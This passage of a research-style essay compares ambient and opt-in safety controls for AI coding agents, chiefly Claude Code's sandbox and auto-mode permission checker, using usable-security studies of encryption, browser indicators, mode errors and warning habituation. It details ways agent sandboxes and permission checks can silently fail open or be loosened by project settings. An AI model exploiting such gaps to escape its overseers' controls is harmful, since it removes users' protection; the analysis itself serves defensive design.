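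The first, `failIfUnavailable`, makes Claude Code exit at startup rather than run commands unsandboxed when a required program is missing or the platform is unsupported. Native Windows is unsupported, so an organisation that sends this strict configuration to every computer will stop Claude Code from opening on its Windows machines. Anthropic suggests applying the configuration only to macOS and Linux, or moving Windows users to WSL2 or a container.

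The sandbox fails closed on some start-up problems without any extra setting. For example, in certain containers bubblewrap is installed but cannot set up the isolated environment it needs. Sandboxed commands fail with an error, so the user knows that something is wrong.

The second setting, `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, controls whether Claude can retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Claude Code allows these retries by default, and in the mode that bypasses permissions it normally runs them without asking the user. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, which the `/sandbox` panel calls "Strict sandbox mode", stops them.

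Strict mode applies only while the sandbox is running. If the sandbox fails to start, commands run without it unless the user has also set `failIfUnavailable`. For example, if a system update removes a program the sandbox requires, a developer's commands can run unsandboxed even in strict mode.

Strict mode also doesn't apply to commands on the exclusion list, which can still run outside the sandbox. By default, a project's settings file can add commands to that list, so a developer who has saved strict mode in their personal settings still has to trust the project not to add commands to it.

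Where someone saves a setting can therefore matter as much as its value. If an administrator forbids retries through managed settings, or a developer does so with a launch flag, Claude Code treats the sandbox as "admin-required" and ignores project settings that would loosen it. Forbidding retries in a developer's personal settings stops them but does not make Claude Code ignore those project settings. The admin-required status does not turn the sandbox on, which requires a separate setting. Even when the sandbox is on and admin-required, developers can exclude commands from it through their personal settings.

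Enabling the sandbox can also reduce approval prompts. In auto-allow mode, commands that stay inside the sandbox usually run without a prompt, even in a session set to Manual mode. This includes commands that change project files, even though the same changes would need approval if made with the file-editing tools. Users who want both the sandbox and the prompts can choose the sandbox's regular permissions mode.

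Anthropic documents a way to check that the sandbox is working. The user asks Claude to run a short list of commands, one of which tries to create a file in the home directory, where sandboxed commands normally cannot write. If Claude offers to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, the user should decline, because the retry would invalidate the test. If the file appears, the user deletes it and opens the `/sandbox` panel to look for the cause.

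Codex has a command that lets users run any program in its sandbox. They can use it to test what the sandbox's limits do, but a successful test does not by itself show that the agent's current session is using those limits.

### Auto mode's move from option to default

When auto mode launched in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, users had to turn it on themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers had to start Claude Code with a special flag and then switch to the mode with a keyboard shortcut. Desktop users had to turn it on in the settings and then select it for a session.

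Anthropic built it because both alternatives to constant permission prompts had drawbacks. The sandbox needed new configuration for each new capability, and skipping all permission checks gave no protection. The prompts were meant to be a compromise between the two, but Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of them.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a study in which Anthropic's checker caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Enterprise customers and API users still had to opt in, which gave administrators time to review the change. Version 2.1.283 then made auto mode the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

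Before August, users on these plans got an approval prompt by default for most consequential actions and had to turn on the permission checker themselves. Now the checker is on by default, and users who want to judge each action must select Manual mode. The new default made the checker an ambient control, which did not require changing how it works.

After the switch, a harmful command that the checker wrongly approves runs without a prompt, and the user may learn of it only from the result. In Manual mode, a user who approves a harmful command has at least been asked about it first.

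The new default leaves some earlier settings in place. Users who had saved another mode keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. Rules that require a prompt for a particular command still apply. But auto mode suspends permission rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let actions skip the checker. These suspended rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

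Claude Code's auto mode, an ambient control, fails closed, whereas its opt-in sandbox fails open unless the user adds a setting. If auto mode is unavailable, for example because the chosen model does not support it, the session starts in Manual mode. If the server that reviews an action returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. This difference reflects Anthropic's design choices and does not establish a general rule about ambient and explicitly invoked controls.

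The new default does not apply to runs without a user present. Since version 2.1.302, these runs start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, and Claude Code denies actions that need approval when no rule or program can grant it. An agent may therefore do less in an automated job than it did in the terminal. If the developer selects auto mode for the job, blocked actions fail but the agent keeps working, even after repeated refusals. In Anthropic's earlier engineering account, repeated refusals ended the run.

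A project file can also affect the starting mode. Claude Code ignores a project file that selects auto mode, to prevent downloaded projects from turning it on. But under the documented order of precedence, Claude Code then applies the built-in default instead of the user's saved mode. That default is now usually auto mode, so a developer who saved Manual mode could apparently still start in auto mode in such a project.

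Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default takes effect. In a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the session, and in VS Code it stays until the user dismisses it. After that, terminal users can see the active mode in the status bar.

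## Experiments comparing automatic with manual protection

Codex and Claude Code protect new users differently because their makers chose different defaults. The closest experiments on how people behave under automatic and manual controls come from encrypted email and messaging. Encryption turns a message into ciphertext, which nobody can read without a secret called a key. Some tools encrypt automatically and others make the user carry out each step, so researchers could give people both kinds and count how many sent private data unprotected. An unencrypted email arrives just as an encrypted one does, so a sender who forgets to encrypt may never find out.

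In a 2013 experiment, people using an automatic encryption tool made more mistakes than people using a manual one. A 2015 retest with two closely matched versions of one tool found no meaningful difference, though it was too small to rule one out. Most mistakes with a recorded cause happened because encryption was not on. Users had to turn it on themselves, even in the versions that the researchers called automatic.

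### A finding from 2013 and its retest

*Confused Johnny* (2013), by Scott Ruoti, Kent Seamons and three colleagues, compared two email encryption tools. Private WebMail, or Pwm, worked inside Gmail, managed the keys and hid the ciphertext. Message Protector, or MP, was a separate desktop program, and its users had to copy the ciphertext into their email. *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes* (2015), by Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, reports that MP's users made fewer mistakes than Pwm's users and did better on a quiz about how the tool protected them. Many of Pwm's users said it encrypted so quickly that they weren't sure it had done anything.

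*Leading Johnny to Water* (Atwater, Bocovich and colleagues, 2015) reports that half of the participants preferred MP. The 2013 team attributed this preference to people trusting encryption more when they take part in it. But their experiment was not designed to measure trust, and the two tools differed in many ways besides automation.

One of those differences was how easily a user could miss the button that turned encryption on. When Atwater and colleagues had three people try Pwm, one overlooked the button and unknowingly sent an unencrypted email, and another nearly did. Two of the three found the button's open padlock icon ambiguous, as it could mean that the message was unlocked or that clicking would unlock it. Hiding the ciphertext could not have caused these mistakes, because they happened before anything was encrypted.

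Ruoti and colleagues retested the 2013 result with two versions of Pwm. They gave the automatic version to 27 people and the manual one to 24, most of them undergraduates. In the automatic version, one click on "Send encrypted" encrypted and sent the message. In the manual version, the first click encrypted the message and displayed the ciphertext, and the user then clicked Gmail's own "Send" button. Each participant completed six tasks, such as sending a Social Security number to a new employer and login details to a spouse.

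The two versions did about equally well. On the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100, the automatic version scored 79.1 and the manual version 81.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. When asked who could read an encrypted message, 85% of the automatic group and 83% of the manual group answered correctly. Participants sent private information unencrypted in six of 306 tasks. Three of those leaks happened before the participants had seen any difference between the versions. Of the other three, one was in the automatic group and two were in the manual group.

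Three leaks are too few to support Ruoti and colleagues' conclusion that manual encryption is highly unlikely to prevent mistakes to any meaningful degree. They calculated that they would have needed 774 participants to detect a 10% difference in understanding or mistakes. Their sample was large enough only to compare the usability scores.

The automatic version may also have had an advantage, because the researchers relabelled Gmail's ordinary send button "Send unencrypted" in that version. They could not do this in the manual version, where the same button also sent encrypted messages. The label gave users of the automatic version an extra warning when they were about to leak a message. If hiding the ciphertext made people less careful, this warning could have masked the effect.

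Both versions improved on the 2013 Pwm. The researchers moved the encryption button to the top of the window, added short tutorials, and introduced a pause of 1.5 seconds per recipient, during which the screen showed the name of the person Pwm was encrypting the message for. Ruoti and colleagues credit such changes with giving automatic encryption the benefits that manual encryption had shown earlier. This is plausible, but they did not test the old Pwm alongside the new one.

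### What "automatic" left to the user

Both versions of Pwm were explicitly invoked controls, not ambient ones. Users had to start Pwm from a browser bookmark each time they opened Gmail, and then turn on encryption for each message. The experiment therefore compared two ways of carrying out encryption that the user had explicitly invoked. The tools that Atwater and colleagues built were also explicitly invoked. One of them worked inside Gmail and encrypted a message only if the user ticked a box labelled "Encrypt this email".

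All three early leaks in the Pwm experiment happened because Pwm was not running. Two participants never started it. The third started it, then reloaded the Gmail page and did not start it again. Pwm ran only in the page where the user had started it, so reloading ended the protection, and the reloaded page looked like ordinary Gmail.

In the experiment by Atwater and colleagues, three of 36 participants sent sensitive information unencrypted, all while using the tool that worked inside Gmail. Two had not noticed the box or the button that read "Send Unencrypted", and were surprised when the researchers pointed them out. The third encrypted the message and then added a readable copy underneath.

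That last case is a failure of coverage, since encryption was on but did not include the added text. Pwm had a milder version of the same problem, because it let users put an unencrypted greeting above the encrypted text. When participants had to send bank details, eight of 51 wrote in the greeting that they were sending their direct deposit information. The account numbers stayed secret, but anyone who could read the greeting would know that the email contained bank details. Seven participants named the greeting as one of their favourite features.

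Manual tools produced other errors. In an early trial of a standalone program by Atwater and colleagues, four of six people encrypted a message for the wrong recipients, because the program could not detect who the email was addressed to. In the manual version of Pwm, one participant thought the message had disappeared after encryption and only later realised that it still had to be sent. Errors like these tend to fail closed, and the intended recipient complains because they can't read the message or don't receive it. Forgetting to tick the encryption checkbox fails open, because the message goes out unencrypted and the recipient has no reason to complain.

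For most of the tasks in the Pwm experiment, participants who sent private data unencrypted received an email pointing out the mistake and asking them to send it again. Four of the six leaks occurred in the first task, so this feedback may have prevented later ones. People using the tool outside the laboratory would not get such an email.

### Feeling protected

People's sense of protection may depend more on what they see than on what a tool does. *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures* (Harbach, 2014) describes a 2012 experiment in which Harbach and three colleagues asked 96 students to send Facebook messages with five mock-ups. One looked exactly like ordinary Facebook, but the researchers told participants that it encrypted their messages. The other four combined manual or automatic encryption with manual or automatic handling of keys. Manual encryption meant clicking an extra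 "Encrypt" button, and manual key handling meant choosing a password for each message and emailing it to the recipient.

| Mock-up | Usability score (0–100) | Felt well protected | Would use for confidential messages (1–5) | Would use for all messages (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visible encryption | 88.2 | 2% | 2.62 | 2.67 |
| Manual encryption, manual keys | 64.3 | 54.2% | 3.19 | 1.87 |
| Automatic encryption, manual keys | 65.9 | 54.2% | 3.35 | 1.87 |
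| Manual encryption, automatic keys | 86.5 | 41.7% | 3.87 | 2.91 |
| Automatic encryption, automatic keys | 89.8 | 40.6% | 3.92 | 3.30 |

The extra "Encrypt" button changed people's sense of security by about one percentage point when keys were automatic and not at all when they were manual. Managing keys manually added about 13 points but made the tool much harder to use. By far the largest gap was between the mock-up with no visible encryption and the other four. Even the most automatic of those four coloured the message box and showed the ciphertext for two seconds before sending.

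Harbach suggests that people do not trust protection that is entirely invisible, but notes that the experiment was not designed to study this. The choice of participants probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers selected students who worried that Facebook could read their private messages, then asked them to believe that a window identical to Facebook's was keeping those messages secret. Nothing on the screen supported the claim, so their doubt was reasonable.

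The answers also don't measure actual security. The mock-ups only simulated sending, and participants could not check whether any of them worked. Someone who felt safer after making up a password and emailing it to a friend was relying on a step that could expose the password.

Atwater and colleagues tested trust more directly and found little sign that seeing ciphertext affects it. Each of their 36 participants used both a tool inside Gmail and a standalone program. The Gmail tool showed the ciphertext to half of them and hid it from the rest. Only one person expressed concern about the hidden version. When asked which tool they trusted more, 69% had no preference, and many of these said they would judge software by its maker's reputation.

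Of the 11 people who trusted one tool more, 10 chose the standalone program, mostly because it was separate from the browser. Atwater and colleagues point out that browsers restrict their extensions more tightly than operating systems usually restrict desktop programs, so these participants had the comparison backwards. The browser may have encouraged the error by displaying security warnings when people installed the extension. Five participants stopped to ask whether they should continue. The standalone program was already installed and produced no such warnings.

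The two experiments hid different things, which may explain why they seem to conflict over invisible protection. In the Facebook control condition, users saw no sign that encryption existed. The version of the Gmail tool that hid the ciphertext displayed "This message is now encrypted" in its place. People may need to know that protection is on, even if they don't need to see how it works. Neither experiment tested this directly, because neither compared a plain status message with no message.

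Later work is mixed. Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2016) watched 25 pairs of novices exchange messages with three secure email systems and concluded that hiding how such a system works can reduce trust in it. Stransky, Wermke and colleagues (2021), in *On the Limited Impact of Visualizing Encryption*, ran five online studies with 683 participants and found that making encryption more visible in a messaging app had a limited effect on how trustworthy, secure and private people perceived the app to be. Their sample was far larger than those of the laboratory studies, but they too measured perceptions, so the result does not show whether visible encryption prevents mistakes.

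### Protection that people have to request

An opt-in control protects people well only if they reliably turn it on when they need it. All but one of the participants recruited by Atwater and colleagues considered it important or very important to keep sensitive messages private, yet none had ever used email encryption. Sixty-seven percent had sent sensitive information by webmail or Facebook, and most of them had taken no precautions.

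Some participants had taken precautions that did not work. One sent sensitive information from a private browsing window, which does not encrypt email. Another put recipients in the BCC field, which hides their addresses from one another but leaves the text readable. Both had deliberately invoked a feature that did not protect against the risk they had in mind, and nothing in the email program would have alerted them to the mistake.

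An earlier experiment by Simson Garfinkel and Robert Miller (2005) tested people's choices with a tool that handled much of the work with encryption keys. Harbach recounts that participants generally understood the advantages of secure email after less than an hour, yet only a third chose encryption for confidential data. Some expected the email program to protect them from mistakes, reasoning that if encryption mattered, a system administrator would have set the program to send only encrypted messages. An optional control can therefore mislead people, who may assume they don't need it because it is off.

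The Pwm experiment gave a more encouraging result. In two of the six tasks, nobody reminded participants to encrypt, and only one of the 102 messages leaked. However, participants had been told to encrypt earlier messages in the same session, and they knew the session was about secure email. The result suggests that people can remember to use a control they have just practised. It provides little evidence about whether they would remember a month later, and Ruoti and colleagues call for a long-term study.

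People who want protection can still fail to get it when a tool is too hard to use. Atwater and colleagues describe the first well-known experiment in this field, by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar (1999), in which only four of 12 participants managed to encrypt a message with PGP. In a 2006 repeat with a newer version, no one succeeded. Users tend to notice failures of this sort. Later tools removed much of the difficulty by managing keys automatically, but users could still forget to ask for encryption, and they are less likely to notice that mistake.

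### The argument over invisible automation

In *Security Automation Considered Harmful?*, Edwards, Poole and Stoll (2007) challenge the idea that users are the weakest link and that software should therefore take over their security decisions. They observe that automation moves those decisions into the system, or to a remote service or organisation that sets a policy and enforces it automatically. They accept that this can help, but dispute that it is a general solution for end users. Their point about where decisions go helps interpret the encryption experiments, which involve separate decisions about whether a message needs protection and how to protect it.

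The evidence for automating key handling is strong. In the Facebook experiment, it raised usability scores by more than 20 points and made people more willing to use encryption for confidential messages. Automation can also help users who don't follow the procedure. When Atwater and colleagues asked participants to write to someone new, 14 of the 36 using the Gmail tool sent the encrypted message without waiting to hear that the recipient had installed the tool. This worked because the tool had already fetched the recipient's key, whereas with a manual key exchange they would have had to wait.

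People who never handle keys might not understand their protection. Several of Atwater's participants misunderstood who could read their messages, and some thought the standalone program was safer because they had to select each recipient. The Pwm experiment found no clear difference in understanding between its two versions, but both managed keys automatically, so it doesn't show whether handling keys would teach people anything useful.

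These results give less support for automating the second decision, because no experiment let a working tool choose which messages to encrypt. People may want to make this choice themselves but doubt that others will make it reliably. More than half of the participants in the Pwm experiment rejected encrypting all their email, although every one of them wanted to encrypt sensitive messages. But when asked to imagine managing a business, many of Atwater's participants said they would want encryption always on for their employees. One worried that staff would forget to tick the box.

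A default could satisfy both wishes by encrypting everything unless the user decides otherwise. It would still impose burdens that a user might not expect. A Pwm recipient, for instance, had to set up the tool before reading an encrypted message. Edwards and colleagues' objection is strongest in cases like this, where a policy set by somebody else has to fit many situations, and weaker against software that carries out a decision the user has already made.

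An automatic control can still be visible to users. The low trust in the Facebook control condition is a reason to show them that protection is on. Participants rated that version lowest for confidential messages, even though it was one of the easiest to use. Distrust matters most when users can refuse a tool. If they cannot refuse it, as with a limit that an administrator imposes, their distrust does not weaken the protection.

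Too much trust could be more dangerous, and these experiments barely tested for it. The researchers did not make automatic encryption fail after the user had turned it on, so they could not observe whether anyone would notice. The silent failures they recorded came from steps left to the user. A fair comparison of which kind of control gives less warning when it fails would have to include automatic protection that stops working. Experiments on missing security indicators come closer to testing this.

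### From sending a message to delegating a task

The findings about activation probably apply to coding agents. A developer who forgets the flag that starts Claude Code's sandbox is much like a participant who forgot to start Pwm, because the commands still work and the task gets done. A developer who moves work to a background session can lose protection the earlier session had, as the participant who reloaded Gmail did. In both settings, the task is no harder without protection, so nothing prompts the user to correct the mistake.

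Automating the technical steps should also help with sandboxes. Developers can benefit from a sandbox without understanding network namespaces, just as email users can benefit from encryption without exchanging keys themselves. Developers still have to decide which folders and internet hosts a project requires. A fixed policy can get this wrong, as it can when choosing which messages to encrypt, and a developer whose work it blocks may be tempted to turn it off.

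An extra click may also matter more with agents, because an agent can propose far more actions in one session than the handful of messages participants sent in the Facebook experiment. Those participants were significantly less willing to use manual than automatic encryption for all their messages. For confidential messages alone, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that people tolerate a manual step for occasional important acts but resent it when it becomes routine.

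The largest difference is that email users write and send the private message themselves. Someone typing a Social Security number can see that it is private, which is a reminder to encrypt it. A developer who asks an agent to fix a failing test gets no such reminder when the test script opens a file of passwords. If the developer has to request the sandbox, they must think of it at the start of the session, before any private data has appeared.

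Manual encryption also differs from an approval prompt, although both add a step before the action. Participants in the email experiments had written the message and knew what it said, whereas a developer answering a prompt has to judge a command that a model wrote, often without seeing the files it will read. The results for manual encryption therefore cannot show how well people supervise agents. Checking afterwards is also harder for the developer, who would first have to find out which of the agent's commands touched the data, while an email user can open the message in the sent folder.

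## Studies of whether people notice missing protection

A silent failure keeps doing harm until someone notices it. To test how often people notice, researchers have removed signs of protection from web browsers and recorded what users did next. Almost everyone carried on when a sign disappeared. Far more people stopped when a full-page warning appeared, although warnings become less effective with repetition.

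### Removing a bank's security signs one at a time

In the 2000s, browsers marked an encrypted connection with "https" in the address bar and a padlock icon. Some banks also displayed a site-authentication image, a picture the customer had chosen in advance, above the password box. Customers were supposed to withhold their password if the picture was missing, since a forged site would not normally have it.

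Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested these signs on 67 customers of one bank. Each participant sat alone at a laptop and logged in to the bank's website four times to look up minor details. The first login was normal. At the second, a program on the laptop removed the "https" and the padlock. At the third, it also removed the picture. At the fourth, it replaced the password page with a warning copied from Internet Explorer 7, which recommended closing the site. The connection to the bank stayed encrypted throughout, even when it looked unsafe.

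Some participants used their own accounts. Others played a doctor with a test account, and the researchers told half of this group that the doctor worried about password security. The table shows how many entered the password anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers excluded anyone whose behaviour they could not confirm.

| Change to the login | Played a role | Played a security-conscious role | Used own account | All |
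|---|---|---|---|---|
| "https" and padlock removed | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 | 63 of 63 |
| Picture removed | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 | 58 of 60 |
| Warning page shown | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 | 30 of 57 |

No participant mentioned the missing "https" when asked about difficulties with the task. Three of them later mentioned "https" or the padlock when explaining how they reacted to another change, so ignorance of these indicators does not fully explain why nobody mentioned it earlier.

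A notice replaced the picture, saying that the bank was upgrading the feature and that customers should call if the picture did not return within 24 hours. The result therefore shows that people accept an excuse for a missing sign, and a forger could supply one too. It doesn't show how many people would overlook a sign that disappeared without explanation. However, people may not need an excuse. Phil Windley suggested in *Security Indicators Are Largely Ignored* (2007) that most customers would assume they had reached a different login page that lacked the feature, since sites such as PayPal had several login pages that looked different.

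The role-playing groups are the weakest part of the evidence, because a participant logging in as an invented doctor has nothing to lose. People using their own accounts behaved more securely than the role players, a difference that chance would produce only about 4% of the time. Schechter and colleagues present this as a warning to other researchers who rely on role play. But excluding the role players barely changes the result for missing signs, since all 27 people with their own money at stake ignored the first change and 23 of 25 ignored the second.

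*Commentary on new usable security research*, a post on Andrew Patrick's website, raises a broader objection that applies to those people as well. It argues that the researchers misunderstood the psychology of taking part in a study and so overestimated how often people ignore such signs in real life. Participants may trust a university to keep them safe, or feel obliged to finish the tasks. Schechter and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and add that people who know they are being watched may also be more careful than usual. Three recruits refused to sign the consent form because of security concerns, so the sample may have lost some of its most cautious members. Another 11 customers could not take part because they did not know about the picture or had never used it, so they could hardly have noticed it was missing.

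### Removing a sign for millions of people

A field experiment avoids most of these problems because people are using their own browsers for their own purposes. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) describe one in *The Web's Identity Crisis*. At the time, Google's Chrome showed a company's legal name beside the web address if the company had proved its legal identity to a certificate issuer. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from 1% of its users, who still saw the padlock, and the researchers compared them with another 1% who saw both. Each group contained millions of copies of the browser.

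Hiding the name barely changed what users did. Users submitted about 43.5 forms per 100 page visits in both groups. When Chrome offered to fill in a saved credit card, users accepted 55.9% of the time without the name and 55.5% with it. The researchers found no significant difference in downloads, time spent on pages or how often users left them.

One measure that did change was how often users opened the panel with details about the site. They did so on 0.25% of page visits when the name was shown and 0.02% when it was hidden. The name may have made them curious, or it may have been a larger target for accidental clicks. Among the 20 most visited sites, one had significantly fewer visits per user without the name, but that measure was not adjusted for how much each person browsed overall.

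Every site in the experiment was genuine, so carrying on was the right decision. A user who noticed the missing name and correctly concluded that nothing was wrong would look the same in the data as one who noticed nothing. The researchers also could not detect subtler reactions, such as choosing a throwaway password. The experiment shows that the missing name rarely changed what people did, which is what matters if the name is meant to stop them from using a forged site.

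In a survey, the same team showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page with the wrong address, one belonging to tinyurl.com, and asked them to identify the site. Eighty-five percent answered Google, and 13% correctly named the site in the address. Six redesigns of the address bar, meant to draw attention to the real domain, did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in.

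### Mode errors

A mode error is acting as if a system were in a different state from the one it is in, such as typing a password without noticing that Caps Lock is on. A developer makes the same error when they mistakenly believe that a sandbox is on and let an agent run a stranger's script, which would be reasonable if the sandbox were on.

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, studied mode errors with a simplified version of vi, a text editor in which the letter keys either move the cursor or insert text, depending on the mode. Twelve experienced users and 12 newcomers inserted a word at dozens of places in a document, while a second computer kept interrupting them with another task. In some conditions they switched modes with keys, and in others they held down a foot pedal while inserting text. In half the conditions, the whole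 screen turned dark pink during text entry.

Both the pedal and the colour reduced errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. It accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in errors, depending on how strictly the researchers counted them, and the colour accounted for 4% to 5%. The pedal also helped people return to the text faster after an interruption, but the colour did not. Adding the colour did not help experienced users who already had the pedal.

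A second experiment tested whether the benefit came from using a foot or from holding the pedal down. Fifteen experienced users tried the keys, the held pedal and a latching pedal, which they pressed once to start inserting text and again to stop. They made the fewest errors with the held pedal. The latching pedal was no better than the keys when the count excluded extra presses of the Escape key, which experts hit out of habit to make sure of the mode. Sellen and colleagues concluded that people keep track of a state better when they have to maintain it themselves. For the same reason, they expect Caps Lock to cause more errors than holding Shift.

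A saved sandbox setting works like the latching pedal, because the developer acts once and afterwards has to remember the setting or look it up. A launch flag works the same way but lasts for only one session. Holding a control down doesn't work for an agent that runs for hours, and Sellen and colleagues recommend this only for brief, frequent states. A visual sign can last for hours, but most, such as the mode name in Claude Code's status bar, are much less conspicuous than a pink screen.

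The pedal has another limitation, which the experiments could not reveal because the editor always obeyed the pedal. Holding it down reminds people what they have asked for, but doesn't show whether the system is doing it. If the sandbox failed to start, a developer holding down a "sandbox" pedal would feel no change. This feedback helps when the user forgot to turn a control on or has turned it off. To show that a control has failed by itself, the signal has to depend on whether the control is actually working.

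### A control that is on but covers less than people think

Even an accurate sign cannot help someone who misunderstands what the control covers. Private browsing is a well-studied example. When the user opens a private window, the browser displays a page explaining the mode. The mode is mainly meant to avoid keeping a record of the session on the user's own device, and it does that. It does little to limit what websites, employers and internet providers can record.

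In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) asked 460 people to imagine a new browser. Each participant read one of 13 explanations of its private mode, then predicted what would happen in 20 situations. Twelve explanations came from real browsers, and the researchers wrote a deliberately vague one for comparison. The table shows how many participants thought private mode gave protection it doesn't, and how many answered wrongly about ordinary browsing in the same situation.

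| Protection that private mode does not give | Believed it did | Wrong about ordinary browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping searches out of a Google account while logged in | 56.3% | 1.5% |
| Preventing websites from estimating the user's location | 40.2% | 5.2% |
| Hiding browsing from an employer on its own network | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| Better protection from viruses | 27.1% | Not asked separately |
| Hiding the device's internet address from websites | 25.2% | 0.7% |
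| Hiding browsing from the government | 22.6% | 4.1% |
| Hiding browsing from the internet provider | 22.0% | 3.0% |

Almost everyone understood the risks of ordinary browsing, so the errors came from mistaken beliefs about the control. Participants were much more accurate about effects they could see on their own device. Ninety-seven percent knew that downloaded files would remain, and 95% knew that the history menu would not list the sites they had visited.

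One participant had tried to check her belief that private mode would stop Google from saving a search. She searched for a phrase and later saw that the browser did not suggest it, which seemed to confirm her belief. But her test only showed that the browser had not saved the search, and Google had probably recorded it anyway. A developer could make a similar mistake by confirming that the sandbox keeps a shell command out of a folder and concluding that the agent cannot read the folder at all.

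Better explanations helped only a little. Participants who read the vague text got an average of 10.4 of 14 scored situations right. Only those who read Chrome's current or previous desktop explanation did significantly better, averaging 11.1 and 11.3. Wu and colleagues suggest that this was because both explanations list parties who can still see the user's activity. Firefox's mobile explanation advertised "tracking protection" without such a list. Among participants who read it, 37% thought private mode hid their browsing from their internet provider, compared with 6% of those who read Firefox's fuller desktop explanation.

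These are beliefs about an imaginary browser, so they don't show how often anyone was harmed. But participants had just read the explanation and could reopen it at any time, so everyday users may know less. *Away From Prying Eyes*, a study of people's recorded browsing, found private mode in only 4% of 167,128 sessions and concluded that users probably switch to it for specific tasks. If those are the tasks they most want to keep private, they are relying on private mode when a gap in its protection would matter most.

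### How well warnings hold up

The warning page was the only change that stopped many of the bank's customers, but few of them had seen one like it before. People respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated, an effect called habituation. Most earlier studies of habituation to security warnings lasted a single session, but *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for longer.

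Researchers first showed 15 people the same set of warnings on five consecutive days while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020), a later imaging study from an overlapping team, also describes brain responses that weaken as an image repeats.

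To measure behaviour as well as attention, Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on people's own Android phones. Each weekday, 102 students chose three apps from an unfamiliar app store and reviewed them. Before each download, the store showed a notice listing what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could, for example, delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card, and that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps. The students saw about five of these notices a day, and roughly a third listed a forbidden permission.

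Students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell to 55% among students whose notices always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose notices varied in colour, symbols or animation. Some of the overall decline may reflect boredom with the study, but boredom is less likely to explain the gap of 21 percentage points between the groups, since both did the same task. Students also rejected more forbidden apps after a day or more without notices, which suggests that showing fewer warnings would help.

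The evidence for warnings comes from field data. Thompson and colleagues cite *Alice in Warningland* by Akhawe and Felt (2013), a large field study of browser warnings, as evidence that people click through warnings less often in real use than in laboratories. They also cite a 2015 study in which Felt and other researchers redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections and reduced the share of people who ignored it. Wu and colleagues cite *Alice in Warningland* as evidence that users often click through warnings, which can be true even if the rate is lower than in laboratories.

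The field data and the app-store experiment are also compatible. Laboratory participants may take more risks because less is at stake, as the role players did with the bank. People also have less chance to get used to a rare full-page warning than to a notice before every download. A coding agent's approval prompt may be more like the download notice, because it appears often and is usually about something harmless.

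### Cues that appear and cues that disappear

A padlock that disappears when a connection is insecure can give users the same information as a warning that appears, but it leaves them more work. They have to remember that the padlock should be there, look for it at the right moment and rule out harmless reasons for its absence. A warning removes the first two steps, and one that blocks the page also forces users to make a decision.

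It can be hard to rule out harmless reasons for either a missing cue or a warning. Suppose a forged page intercepts one login in 10,000, and the customer's picture is missing from 1% of genuine logins because of maintenance or a different page layout. About 101 of every 10,000 logins would lack the picture, but only one would be an attack, so a customer who carried on would usually be right. A warning with as many false alarms would be no more informative, and people would also come to pay less attention to it. Warnings therefore work best when they are rare and usually correct.

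The bank experiment fits this account but cannot measure the difference. Two of 25 people using their own accounts stopped when the picture disappeared, and 14 of 22 stopped when the warning appeared. The warning came last, after two other suspicious changes, and it also blocked the page and described the danger, so Schechter and colleagues caution against comparing the cues. Thompson and colleagues nevertheless recommend active warnings over signs that people have to look for. The slides for their talk contrast a car's "check engine" light with an imaginary "engine OK" light, and show how Chrome was phasing out its equivalent of the "engine OK" light, the word "Secure" beside the address.

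A cue that appears when a control fails has its own weakness, because software must detect the failure and still be able to report it. A "check engine" light that has lost power stays dark, just as it would if the engine were healthy, whereas an "engine OK" light would go out. How much either kind of cue can help with an agent's controls depends on the type of failure.

| Failure type | Could a status sign disappear? | Could a warning appear? |
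|---|---|---|
| Never on | The sign is absent from the start, so the user sees no change | Only if the software knows that the control should be on |
| Lapsed | Yes, if the sign depends on the control's actual operation | Yes, if something still running detects the change |
| Not covering | No, because the control is still on | Only if the software recognises that the action lies outside the control |
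| Wrong decision | No, because the control is working as designed | Only if a second check disagrees with the first |

In the first row, ambient controls have an advantage. Codex's sandbox is on by default, so Codex can treat a missing component as a fault and warn the user at start-up. If a developer forgets the flag for Claude Code's sandbox, the software cannot distinguish the omission from a deliberate choice. The only cue is that a sign is missing, and the developer may not be looking for it. An organisation can remove the ambiguity by requiring the sandbox in its managed settings.

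An ambient control can still fail without a warning. Landlock's sample code drops some restrictions on older kernels and prints nothing, though it could report them. If software instead refuses to start when protection is missing, as Claude Code can, the user doesn't have to notice a cue.

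## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Users can overlook a missing padlock but not an approval prompt, though they can still approve the wrong action. In the 2026 experiments on approval prompts, people stopped between 14% and 76% of the bad actions. The lowest figure comes from the study most like everyday work with a coding agent.

### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

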